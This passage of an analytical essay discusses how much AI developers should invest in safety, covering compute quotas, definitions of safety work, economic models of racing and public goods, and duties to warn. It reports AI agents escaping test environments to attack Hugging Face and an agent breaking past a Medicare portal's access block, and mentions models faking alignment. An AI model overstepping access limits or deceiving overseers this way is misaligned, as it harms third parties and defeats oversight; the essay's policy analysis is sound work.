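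It is also unclear why the two should be comparable. Drug companies often spend more on testing a compound than on finding it, because a bad drug can kill people and trials provide good evidence of whether it will. The maker of a calendar app needs hardly any such testing. The reasonable amount to spend depends on how great the danger is and how much of it the money would remove, and the one-third figure is not based on either. It is best understood as a call to make safety a main part of the work.

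The demand is also hard to compare with Anthropic's 6%. It includes "ethical use", which covers matters such as fairness that need not involve serious harm. It also concerns money, while the 6% is a share of compute. For example, a hypothetical developer with a $10 billion R&D budget might spend $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on staff. If 6% of the compute spending ($480 million) and 30% of the staff spending ($600 million) went to safety, safety would get 10.8% of the budget, nearly twice its 6% share of compute.

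Even if every employee of this developer worked on safety, it would be spending $2.48 billion of the $3.33 billion needed to reach one-third, and it would have to spend the rest on compute. Since safety research tends to need less compute than training, a quota in money might push a developer to run expensive experiments that its safety researchers don't much want.

### The AI Futures Project's 25%

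*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, specifies shares of compute instead. It suggests that the American government could require frontier developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Developers would have to publish the safety research, or could donate the compute to outside nonprofits.

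These are shares of all compute, including what serves customers, so 25% for safety is much more demanding than it looks. The remaining 30% of compute would be split into 25% for safety and 5% for capabilities, which gives safety about 83% of R&D compute. Anthropic reported a safety share of 6%, measured on nearly the same base.

The group wants the shares mainly to slow capability research, and would apply them in full around when AI can take over all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median guesses for that date run from 2027 to 2030. Safety research is a good use for the compute that a slowdown would free. That is a reason to devote a lot of compute to safety after a slowdown, but it does not show that a 25% share for safety is better than a 15% share with 80% for customers. The group offers the numbers only as examples, in a post that it says took most of a week. *Safety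 Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, a choice that a minimum for safety alone leaves to the company.

The AI Futures Project gives a better argument for its starting minimum of about 5%. It chose a figure low enough to do little damage even if companies in effect spent all of it on capability. The government would then adjust the rules until the research advanced safety without advancing capability much, and only afterwards raise the minimum to something like 25%. For now, the group recommends trying a minimum between 5% and 20%.

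Even 5% of all compute would be a fairly large step, since it comes to 10% of R&D compute for a developer that uses half its compute for R&D. But the argument shows only that the trial would be safe, not that 5% would provide enough safety.

A November 2026 post on a web forum also called for 25%, starting when models reach a set level of capability, and based the figure on the cost of nuclear plants. The capability threshold is easier to defend than the percentage, because more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Nuclear power may show that an industry can bear heavy safety costs, though its critics and some of its supporters would say that those costs have stopped plants from being built. Reactor engineers can also calculate fairly well what a backup pump or a containment building will do, but AI researchers have no comparable set of safety measures to buy, so a share that suits a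 reactor may be far too high or too low for a model.

### The case against a percentage

A sceptic can reasonably object to requiring developers to spend any fixed share of their budget on safety. We don't usually judge a car's safety by the fraction of the maker's research budget that went on brakes. Under a quota, a developer that found a way to make its models safe for half the money would still have to spend the full amount, while a rival could meet the quota with research that achieved nothing.

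The think tank IFP instead proposes thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If a developer crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources from that research to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. This fits the contribution principle better than a flat percentage, since a developer that creates little risk would be asked for little. It also suits those who think developers owe little, because developers would face demands only once there was evidence of danger.

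Limiting risk directly would require someone to measure it. An auditor can check how many machines ran safety experiments last month much more easily than whether a model might one day deceive its makers. The AI Futures Project calls shares of compute an imperfect proxy and would ideally limit the risk itself, but it says this would take more preparation and be difficult to do competently.

### What counts as safety work?

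A share of compute is easy to audit only if people agree on what counts as safety work, and many techniques make a model both safer and easier to sell. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The technique came partly out of safety research, and it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT because it can teach a model to follow ordinary requests as well as refuse dangerous ones.

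*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, with the same models' general capability. On many of the tests, the two rose together. A company could therefore train a bigger model and describe the resulting rise in its safety scores as progress in safety. Models and tests have both changed a lot since then, but the comparison is still useful. If a safety score rises no more than expected from the gain in general capability, the money spent on "safety" may have bought nothing extra.

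A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer, whatever the developer's reason for improving it. But the developer would have made the improvement anyway to sell the model, so listing the whole cost as safety investment is misleading.

Someone still has to decide how to count work that serves both safety and capability. Anthropic's rule covers only an even split, which it counts as capability. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sort a developer's compute into five main categories: serving customers, running classifiers that check for misuse, capability R&D, non-capability R&D, and idle machines. Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, since they count work with any positive effect on capability as capability R&D, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

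Suppose 90% of a project's benefit comes from making models more honest and 10% from making them better at arithmetic. Anthropic would probably count it as safety work, but Dean and Larsen would count it as capability work. Their strictness makes sense because they want to verify that a company has slowed its capability research. A company that wanted to cheat would label capability work as something else, so Dean and Larsen would rather count too much of it than too little. But the same rule would undercount the safety work of a developer that was honestly trying to make its products safe.

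A developer's measured safety investment depends heavily on how it is defined. For example, three people could add up the safety investment of a hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion on R&D in a year and reach very different totals.

| R&D spending | Cost | Narrow count | Middle count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying whether models deceive their testers | $50 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
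| Tests for dangerous abilities, monitors and misuse filters | $100 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $150 million | No | No | Yes |
| Making models more capable | $700 million | No | No | No |
| **Share counted as safety** | | **5%** | **15%** | **30%** |

The developer could publish any of the three percentages without lying. If it also spends $1 billion on serving customers and includes that in the total, the shares fall to 2.5%, 7.5% and 15%. A reported "15%" might be the middle count as a share of R&D or the broad count as a share of the larger total.

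The narrow count shows how much new knowledge about AI safety the company is paying for, but it is a poor measure of whether the company takes care, because it leaves out testing. The broad count includes too much, since the developer would have done much of the instruction training anyway for commercial reasons. In principle, it should include only the spending beyond that. If the developer would have spent $120 million on that training just to please customers, the extra is $30 million and the safety share is 18%. But only the developer can say what it would have spent, and even it may not know.

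Whether to subtract the commercial benefit of safety work from its cost depends on why we are asking. A developer that tests its models properly has taken a precaution it owes, even if the tests also please its customers. But if the developer says it has already sacrificed enough for safety and should not have to do more, only the net cost counts.

The AI Futures Project hopes to avoid most of these arguments by having auditors check that a developer published its work, instead of judging whether the work was about safety. If a developer used its safety compute to find a cheaper way of training models, it would pay for the whole experiment and every competitor could read the result. The developer would gain no lead, so it would have little reason to cheat.

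This idea is clever, but the group itself points out a drawback. The most important safety experiments may be those on the code and methods a company really uses, which no company wants to publish. A company might test a simplified version instead and learn less. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that would reveal how a model is built, and let researchers appeal to the auditors for more. Each exception brings back some of the judgement that the scheme was meant to avoid.

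### Gaps in the research

Even an agreed percentage would not show whether the money goes to the right problems. Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, argue that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps that companies leave. In a 2024 review, they and a colleague had sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers in three areas, and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on them:

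- deliberately building small models with dangerous tendencies in order to study them;
- the safety of many AI systems acting together;
- designing AI from the start so that its safety is easier to establish.

A count of papers misses research that companies don't publish, and this one is now old. Developers have since published more on the first topic, including Anthropic's work from late 2024 on models that pretend to share their trainers' aims. The second topic has become more pressing because the behavior of large numbers of agents now affects Anthropic's own operations. According to Soni, the company had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Under the contribution principle, it can't leave research on this behavior to philanthropists.

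Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a more recent review that also covers Meta and xAI and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which includes their plans for controlling very advanced AI, their technical safety research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta and xAI failed. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

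Nobody can convert these grades into a share of a budget. They also depend on the panel's standards and on what the institute, which campaigns on AI risk, chose to assess. xAI did not return the institute's questionnaire, so the reviewers may have missed work it does in private. But a company that wants credit for such work can describe it, as Google DeepMind and Meta could in their replies.

The panel also doubted whether two popular lines of research would be enough: interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, and monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention". A developer may discover that its model is planning to deceive people and still not know how to train a model that won't. This objection slightly undervalues detection, because a developer that spots the problem in time can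 decide not to release the model. However, it would have to be willing to accept the delay, and the cost of that delay would not appear in its safety budget.

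## How could the right amount of safety investment be worked out?

Economists decide how much to spend on flood walls and vaccines by comparing the cost with the harm prevented. Their rule is to keep spending until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of harm, which amounts to applying the Hand formula to one precaution after another. Neither the call for one-third of R&D budgets nor the proposal for 25% of compute was based on this comparison, but a few economists have now tried it for AI. A developer acting in its own interest will usually stop spending on safety too early.

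### Safety as a public good

A public good is something that everyone can use without using it up and that nobody can easily be kept from using. A low risk of AI catastrophe is a public good. If a developer's research makes an engineered pandemic less likely, it protects a farmer in Kenya as well as the developer's shareholders, but the developer can't charge the farmer for that protection. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company pays the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit. Each company also has a reason to free-ride, which means letting others pay for safety while still benefiting from it.

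Some safety work, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting customers, mostly benefits the company that does it. A safety method that a developer keeps secret is what economists call a club good, because many could use it at once but the owner can exclude them. Even so, if the method prevents a pandemic, people outside the company benefit without knowing how it works.

An invented example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose there are four equal AI labs, and the world's expected loss from AI accidents is 3600/S, where S is the labs' total safety spending and both amounts are in billions of dollars. The expected loss is $360 billion if the labs spend $10 billion in total, and falls to $180 billion if they spend $20 billion. Each lab would bear 5% of the loss through lawsuits, lost sales and damaged property, and everyone else would bear the remaining 80%.

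One more dollar of spending lowers the world's expected loss by 3600/S² dollars. A lab that acts alone counts only its own 5% of that, or 180/S², and stops when this falls to one dollar, at S = √180, or about 13.4. If the four labs agree to do what is best for them as a group, they count 20% of the loss and stop at √720, or about 26.8. Someone who counted everybody's losses would stop at √3600, or 60.

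| | Labs act alone | Labs cooperate | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety spending | 13.4 | 26.8 | 60 |
| Expected loss to the world | 268.3 | 134.2 | 60 |
| Spending plus loss | 281.7 | 161.0 | 120 |
| Cost to each lab (spending plus its share of the loss) | 16.8 | 13.4 | 18 |
| Loss to everyone else | 214.7 | 107.3 | 48 |

When the labs act alone, the next dollar spent on safety would prevent $20 of expected loss. No lab spends it, because the lab would save itself only $1 of the $20.

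Cooperation doubles the spending and leaves every lab better off, but the total is still less than half of the optimum. The labs have no selfish reason to go further, because at 60, each would be worse off than if they had never cooperated. Four labs could therefore sign an agreement in good faith, follow it fully, and still spend far too little.

Liability would help. If courts could make the four labs split the entire loss equally, labs acting alone would spend 30 and cooperating labs would spend 60. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so courts could not make the labs cover the entire loss from the worst disasters.

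In the example, if one lab raised its spending from 3.4 to 5, the others would each do best by cutting back until the total was 13.4 again. The first lab would save its rivals money without making anyone safer. This result is extreme because the example treats every safety dollar as a perfect substitute for every other. In reality, a lab's tests of its own model can't replace a rival's tests of a different one.

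### Racing to be first

Unlike the four labs, real developers have something to gain from arriving first, and time spent on safety may let a rival do so.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to win, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed. Similarly, if the four-lab example instead had eight labs that each bore 2.5% of the loss, they would spend 9.5 in total on safety rather than 13.4.

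When there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the authors' public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster while building the technology they warn about, and why they might sincerely want a government to restrain them along with everyone else.

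In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify such a race among three labs during a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, the racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the research pace that was best for the three labs jointly, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. Requiring each lab to devote 25% of its compute to safety, without limiting its speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%.

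Cooperation achieves much more here than in the four-lab example. A catastrophe in Gan's model destroys everything the labs own, while they lose little from delay, so they have strong selfish reasons to wait once they can trust each other to do the same. But he does not call the 69-month pace a social optimum. It leaves out the losses of people outside the labs, which would favour more caution, and the benefits that customers lose through delay, which would favour less.

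Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down as well. Gan finds that rivals slow only part of the way, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In the four-lab example, rivals cancel the whole benefit of one lab's effort, because a lab that adds money to a common pot lets its rivals add less. Slowing down has a different effect because it removes some of the rivals' reason to hurry.

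Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but does not address speed. He concludes that the audits may reduce risk but will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster.

### How one lab should divide its compute

Even a lab that wanted to spend more on safety would have to take the compute from something else. In Gan's other paper of November 2026, on the allocation of compute, a hypothetical regulator decides how to divide a single lab's compute during the same 18-month takeoff. At the start, 50% of the lab's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

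Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff, at this pace:

pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the lab's total compute, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of research when the lab can use a model of capability F to help with it. Gan assumes that this productivity grows tenfold by the end. He sets ε at one half, so the pace rises with the square root of research compute. If the lab halves its research share, the pace at a given date and level of capability falls only to 71%. Growth in total compute limits the delay, so the lab finishes in about 22 months instead of 18.

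A second equation gives the danger in each month:

monthly risk = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−knowledge)

State risk is the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use for another month, when someone may misuse it or it may act against its developer's intentions. Step risk is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Going slowly does not reduce step risk by itself, since the lab still takes the same steps, and it adds state risk because the lab spends more months at each capability level. In this framework, slowing down makes people safer only by letting safety researchers learn more before each new step.

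What they learn reduces both risks from then on. A year of safety research at the starting rate cuts every later risk to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

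### Should customers or capability research pay?

If the lab takes compute for safety from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If it takes the compute from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At the allocation Gan examines, moving a unit of compute from research to safety reduces risk by 25% more than moving a unit from customers.

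But slower research also hurts customers. They get better models later, and they wait longer for the lab to finish its capability research and hand over the compute. The size of this second loss determines whether the compute for safety should come only from customers' service or from capability research as well. If customers could use all the freed compute at once, their share would jump from 45% to 95%. Delay would then hurt them a lot, and they would lose less by giving up some service during the takeoff. If the freed machines were suited only to training and customers stayed at 45%, delay would hurt them little, and capability research should give up compute too. The answer changes at the point where customers could use 63.5% of compute after the takeoff.

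The starting split of compute also matters, because when capability research takes a large share, trimming it by one percentage point causes little delay. Gan finds that above a research share of 64%, extra safety compute should come from research no matter how much compute customers could use later. He notes that in the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. This suggests that extra safety compute should come from capability research, but it isn't decisive, because research alone may have taken less than 64%.

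These answers also depend on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. Gan assumes that four times the service is worth twice as much. If it were worth nearly three times as much, customers should pay even when they could never use the freed compute.

### Why early safety work is worth more

Gan limits the sacrifice to 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. If the lab uses this to devote a steady 14.8% of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. If it makes the same sacrifice early, starting with more than a third of its compute in safety and tapering to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51%.

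Timing alone therefore accounts for nearly seven percentage points. Knowledge gained in the first month protects people in every later month, including the last few, when most of the danger comes. The lab's compute and models are also weakest early on, so customers lose less when they give up a share of the compute.

The case for early work depends on safety research being about as productive at the start of the takeoff as at the end. Someone who expects AI systems to do much of the research may doubt this. Gan calculates that later work would become more valuable only if the productivity of safety research rose more than threefold over the takeoff, and quickly. His main scenario also assumes that what researchers learn from weak models remains just as useful for strong ones. If it doesn't, some of the early effort is wasted.

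If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the same kind of plan lowers it to 14%. Neither result is a forecast. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and says that they are judgments. He also sets the strength of safety research to match a judgment that a 12-month pause at the beginning would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The model lets people who accept these assumptions compare plans, but it provides no evidence that safety research works that well.

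### How much should society spend?

Gan's 11.5% is also a choice. A sacrifice three times as large would lower the 51% to about 34%, and one six times as large would lower it to about 21%. Deciding which sacrifice is right requires putting a value on the lives at stake.

Jones (2025) works out how much to invest in AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide which safety rules are worth their cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up almost 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

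Not all of the $100,000 is worth spending, because money may fail to remove the risk. Jones's formula multiplies three things:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a cautious first estimate, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a 1% risk of extinction, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% as much on reducing the risk as on consumption.

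In his fuller model, half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. If society also gave weight to one future generation of the same size, the best share to spend would be 29.5%.

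Jones rests his case on ten million simulations rather than on the estimate that a country should spend a sixth of its output on AI safety, which few readers will believe. He varied the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life across the simulations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. Society should spend at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and nothing in 33%.

Small changes in the assumptions can change the answer a lot. If spending a year's output would remove a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, with everything else the same, the best amount to spend would be zero. The average of 8.1% also depends on the ranges Jones chose for his simulations. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

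Jones takes the progress of AI as given and asks how much money society should spend to make it safer. Gan instead assumes a sacrifice of fixed size and asks which use of compute should be cut back, and when. Only Gan allows society to reduce the risk by delaying AI as well as by spending money, so Jones's percentages may be too high if delay would reduce the risk with less loss to society than spending would.

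### Do commercial incentives already do enough?

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry had no need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. One can fairly argue from this that a company will pay for safety even if nobody requires it to, because a company whose models do harm loses customers, faces lawsuits and invites regulation.

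Labs do have such incentives. The four labs in the example spend 13.4 purely out of self-interest. OpenAI took on the cost of its new monitoring soon after the Hugging Face break-in, when it had an obvious commercial reason to reassure people.

Self-interest might be enough under some conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two profit-maximising firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. According to Gan's summary, the firms may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. So Zuckerberg's view is most plausible for dangers that would clearly ruin the developers themselves.

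It is much less plausible for a disaster that kills many people but leaves most developers in business. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to release AI too early for society's good, even when the timing that would maximise their joint profit is also good for society, because each firm gains from moving first. In the four-lab example, labs acting alone would reach the optimum only if *each* of them expected to bear the world's entire loss.

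Meta's delay shows that a company will sometimes wait. To show that it waited long enough, Meta would have to compare the cost of further delay with the danger to everyone, including people who will never be its customers.

### Would warning signs prompt the same work?

A less familiar objection is that even if developers spend too little today, extra spending may not change much. Suppose a foundation pays a university to find a way to stop AI agents from leaking passwords. If developers would have done the work six months later to keep their customers, the foundation has mostly saved them money.

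A stronger version of the objection is that safety work done today replaces work that warning signs would have prompted anyway. People take more care after an accident and relax when nothing has gone wrong for a while, as drivers slow down after passing a crash and speed up again a few miles later. Safety work that prevents small accidents may therefore also prevent the alarm that would have led companies and governments to do more.

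This is probably partly right. OpenAI introduced its new monitoring only after Hugging Face suffered a break-in. But waiting for warnings means that others get hurt first, as Hugging Face did. It also delays safety work, and in Gan's model the early work protects people for longest. And nobody can count on a small accident coming before a large one.

The objection is useful as advice to donors because it suggests paying for research that developers have little commercial reason to do, such as work on the gaps that Delaney and Guest identified. A developer that funds outside research could follow the same advice. But the objection does not excuse a developer from taking precautions with its own models. If a developer skipped its tests and a hospital was attacked as a result, the lessons the industry learned would not justify the harm to the hospital.

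### Could useful work run out before money does?

Extra money can't immediately increase the number of experienced researchers or buy experiments that nobody has thought of. Suppose the four labs could find only $20 billion worth of useful safety work this year. The best total spending for the year would then be $20 billion instead of $60 billion. Labs acting alone would still fall short, spending $13.4 billion, but cooperating labs would be willing to pay for all of the useful work. So if this objection is right, cooperation among the labs could be enough for now.

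Both Gan and Jones allow for diminishing returns. In Gan's model, nearly tripling safety's share of compute, from 5% to 14.8%, makes researchers learn only about 36% faster. Jones considers a case in which society could remove at most a fifth of the risk, however much it spent. The best amount to spend then falls from 15.8% of output to 5.9%, which is still a very large sum. But his simulations in which society should spend nothing are mainly those where the risk is low and money also does little to reduce it, and no one can rule out those conditions.

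A shortage of good safety projects may be a reason for a developer to slow down instead of spending more money. Gan finds that slowing capability research makes more sense when most safety learning needs no extra compute, because the learning continues during the delay. A developer can postpone a model by a month without finding new researchers, though it will lose some sales. Training more researchers would help in the longer term, but money spent on that this year won't make this year's models safer.

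### An efficient total does not say who owes it

At the social optimum in the four-lab example, the labs spend 60 in total. Each lab is about $1.2 billion worse off than if all had acted alone, while everyone else is $167 billion better off. The public could therefore pay the labs $5 billion to make the change, which would leave nobody worse off, or it could make the labs bear the cost. Total spending is 60 either way, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

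Someone who thinks developers owe little may argue that taxpayers should pay for safety, as they do for other public goods such as lighthouses. This is reasonable for research that would be useful whoever built AI, but much less convincing for the risks of a developer's own models, because the developer creates those risks. Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn that calling AI safety a shared responsibility must not make leading developers less accountable.

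Jones's totals are also far too large for developers to owe alone. One per cent of American output is about $290 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Shulman and Thornley argue from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research. Developers would pay much of this tax, as would their customers if prices rose. Even if the efficient total is known, how to divide it still depends on who created the risk, who can afford to pay and who profits.

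Adding up everyone's gains and losses can also hide a wrong done to some people for the benefit of others. Keating argued for standards stricter than the Hand formula partly for this reason, and a more exact estimate of the costs would not resolve the problem.

The models do have more limited implications for what developers owe others. A developer can't defend its safety budget just by showing that it matches what its rivals spend, or what would suit the industry, because in a market like this one both amounts are likely to be too low. And if early safety work is worth more, a developer that promises to invest heavily once its AI models become dangerous will achieve less than it would by spending the same money today.

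## When must a developer warn others of a danger it has found?

Warnings are the easiest safety information to justify requiring from developers, because they take little effort to give and the people at risk often can't protect themselves without them. For example, a hospital can't fix a security flaw in its computers if only the developer knows about it.

In many cases, the developer also created the danger it found. Suppose its AI agent, during a test, breaks into a hospital's computers through a flaw that has been there for years. The developer must tell the hospital about the break-in because its own agent did it, a duty supported by the contribution principle. It must also report the flaw, and would have to even if the agent had only noticed it. The duty of rescue supports this second requirement.

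A warning doesn't replace precautions. A haulier can't make worn brakes acceptable by telephoning ahead to the villages on the route.

### Makers, therapists and people who find software flaws

American law does not generally require strangers to help one another, but it makes exceptions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises such rules in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) deals with a seller who learns of a danger after the sale. The seller must warn if a reasonable person would, which means that all four of these conditions hold:

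1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can assume they are unaware of the risk.
3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Suppose a developer finds that its model sometimes drops a decimal point when hospitals use it to summarise drug charts. The developer knows whom to write to because the hospitals have accounts, and the hospitals can stop using the model the same day. All four conditions hold. The second condition would be harder to meet if people had downloaded the model anonymously, though a public notice might reach some of them.

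Some states don't recognise the duty in Section 10, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. The section covers only products that someone has sold or distributed, so it would not apply to a model that a developer uses only in its own tests.

*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) concerned a danger that the defendants had not created. A patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds, or should find, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or taking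 other steps.

The duty in *Tarasoff* rests on the therapist's special relationship with the patient. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court refused to extend it to a threat against no one in particular. A developer has far more control over its own agent than a therapist has over a patient, and it usually breaks no confidence by reporting what the agent did. Its case for silence is therefore weaker than the therapist's. (It is stronger when the danger comes from something a user wrote in a private chat.)

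Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, security researchers who find a flaw in another organisation's software tell the owner privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, and the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between finders and owners, allows 45. This waiting period keeps criminals from learning of the flaw before the owner has fixed it. It starts when the owner is told, so the custom does not justify a delay in telling the owner.

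This custom works less well for flaws in AI models. It depends on the owner being able to fix the flaw, but a developer may not know how to stop its model from deceiving people. It also works best when the flaw affects only one owner's product, but a string of nonsense text that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat those of ten others.

### Aviation and the near miss

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

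The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. If a pilot climbs to the wrong altitude by mistake and no harm results, she can describe what happened to NASA, whose analysts remove her name and alert anyone who could fix the cause.

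The FAA may still learn of the pilot's error from a radar record and find that she broke the rules. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported the error within ten days, it was inadvertent, and the FAA has found no violation by her in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. This gives her a reason to report an honest mistake without letting reckless pilots use reports to escape punishment.

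AI developers also have near misses, such as when an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails. Outsiders can't complain about these incidents because they don't know about them, but another developer running a similar test could learn from them, as TWA's pilots could have learned from United's pilots.

The comparison is imperfect because pilots are on the plane and so have a personal reason to want hazards fixed. A company might also report every minor problem to gain immunity, so the exceptions for recklessness and actual harm would matter at least as much as they do in aviation.

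### The attack on Hugging Face

The first case of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, shows what happened without such a system.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees models under test reaching the open internet |
| June | An alert fails to stop the evaluation |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and reports it to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it |
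| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so in public |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives details at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the signs in May and June, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports the July announcements. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was to blame when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of OpenAI's login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

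Hugging Face had a right to know who had attacked it as soon as OpenAI had good reason to suspect its own agents. Knowing the source mattered even though Hugging Face had contained the attack, because a company that thinks criminals have its data will prepare for blackmail. OpenAI went public a day after its finding, which seems prompt enough.

In late May, OpenAI's main duty to outsiders was to stop the tests or contain them. It could hardly have warned Hugging Face specifically, since nobody knew where the agents would go. But it could have told other developers that models were getting out of this kind of test environment. Those developers had a weaker claim to that news than Hugging Face later had, because they weren't OpenAI's victims. They still had a good claim, since a short message might have led them to check their own tests.

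Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other companies' systems. The developer owed each of those companies a direct message, which a public report does not replace.

Other developers and the public then needed enough detail to judge whether it could happen again. Within three days of the announcement, AI executives were asking for those details (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report 36 days after the announcement. That is a reasonable time for a full investigation, but a page explaining how the agents got out could have come much sooner.

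OpenAI also asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether it should have acted on the signs in May and June.

### The Medicare portal

In the second case, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. When Australia's Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some data, the agent found a way in and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a fairly exact timeline, in Australian time, based on government emails tabled in the Australian parliament.

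| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
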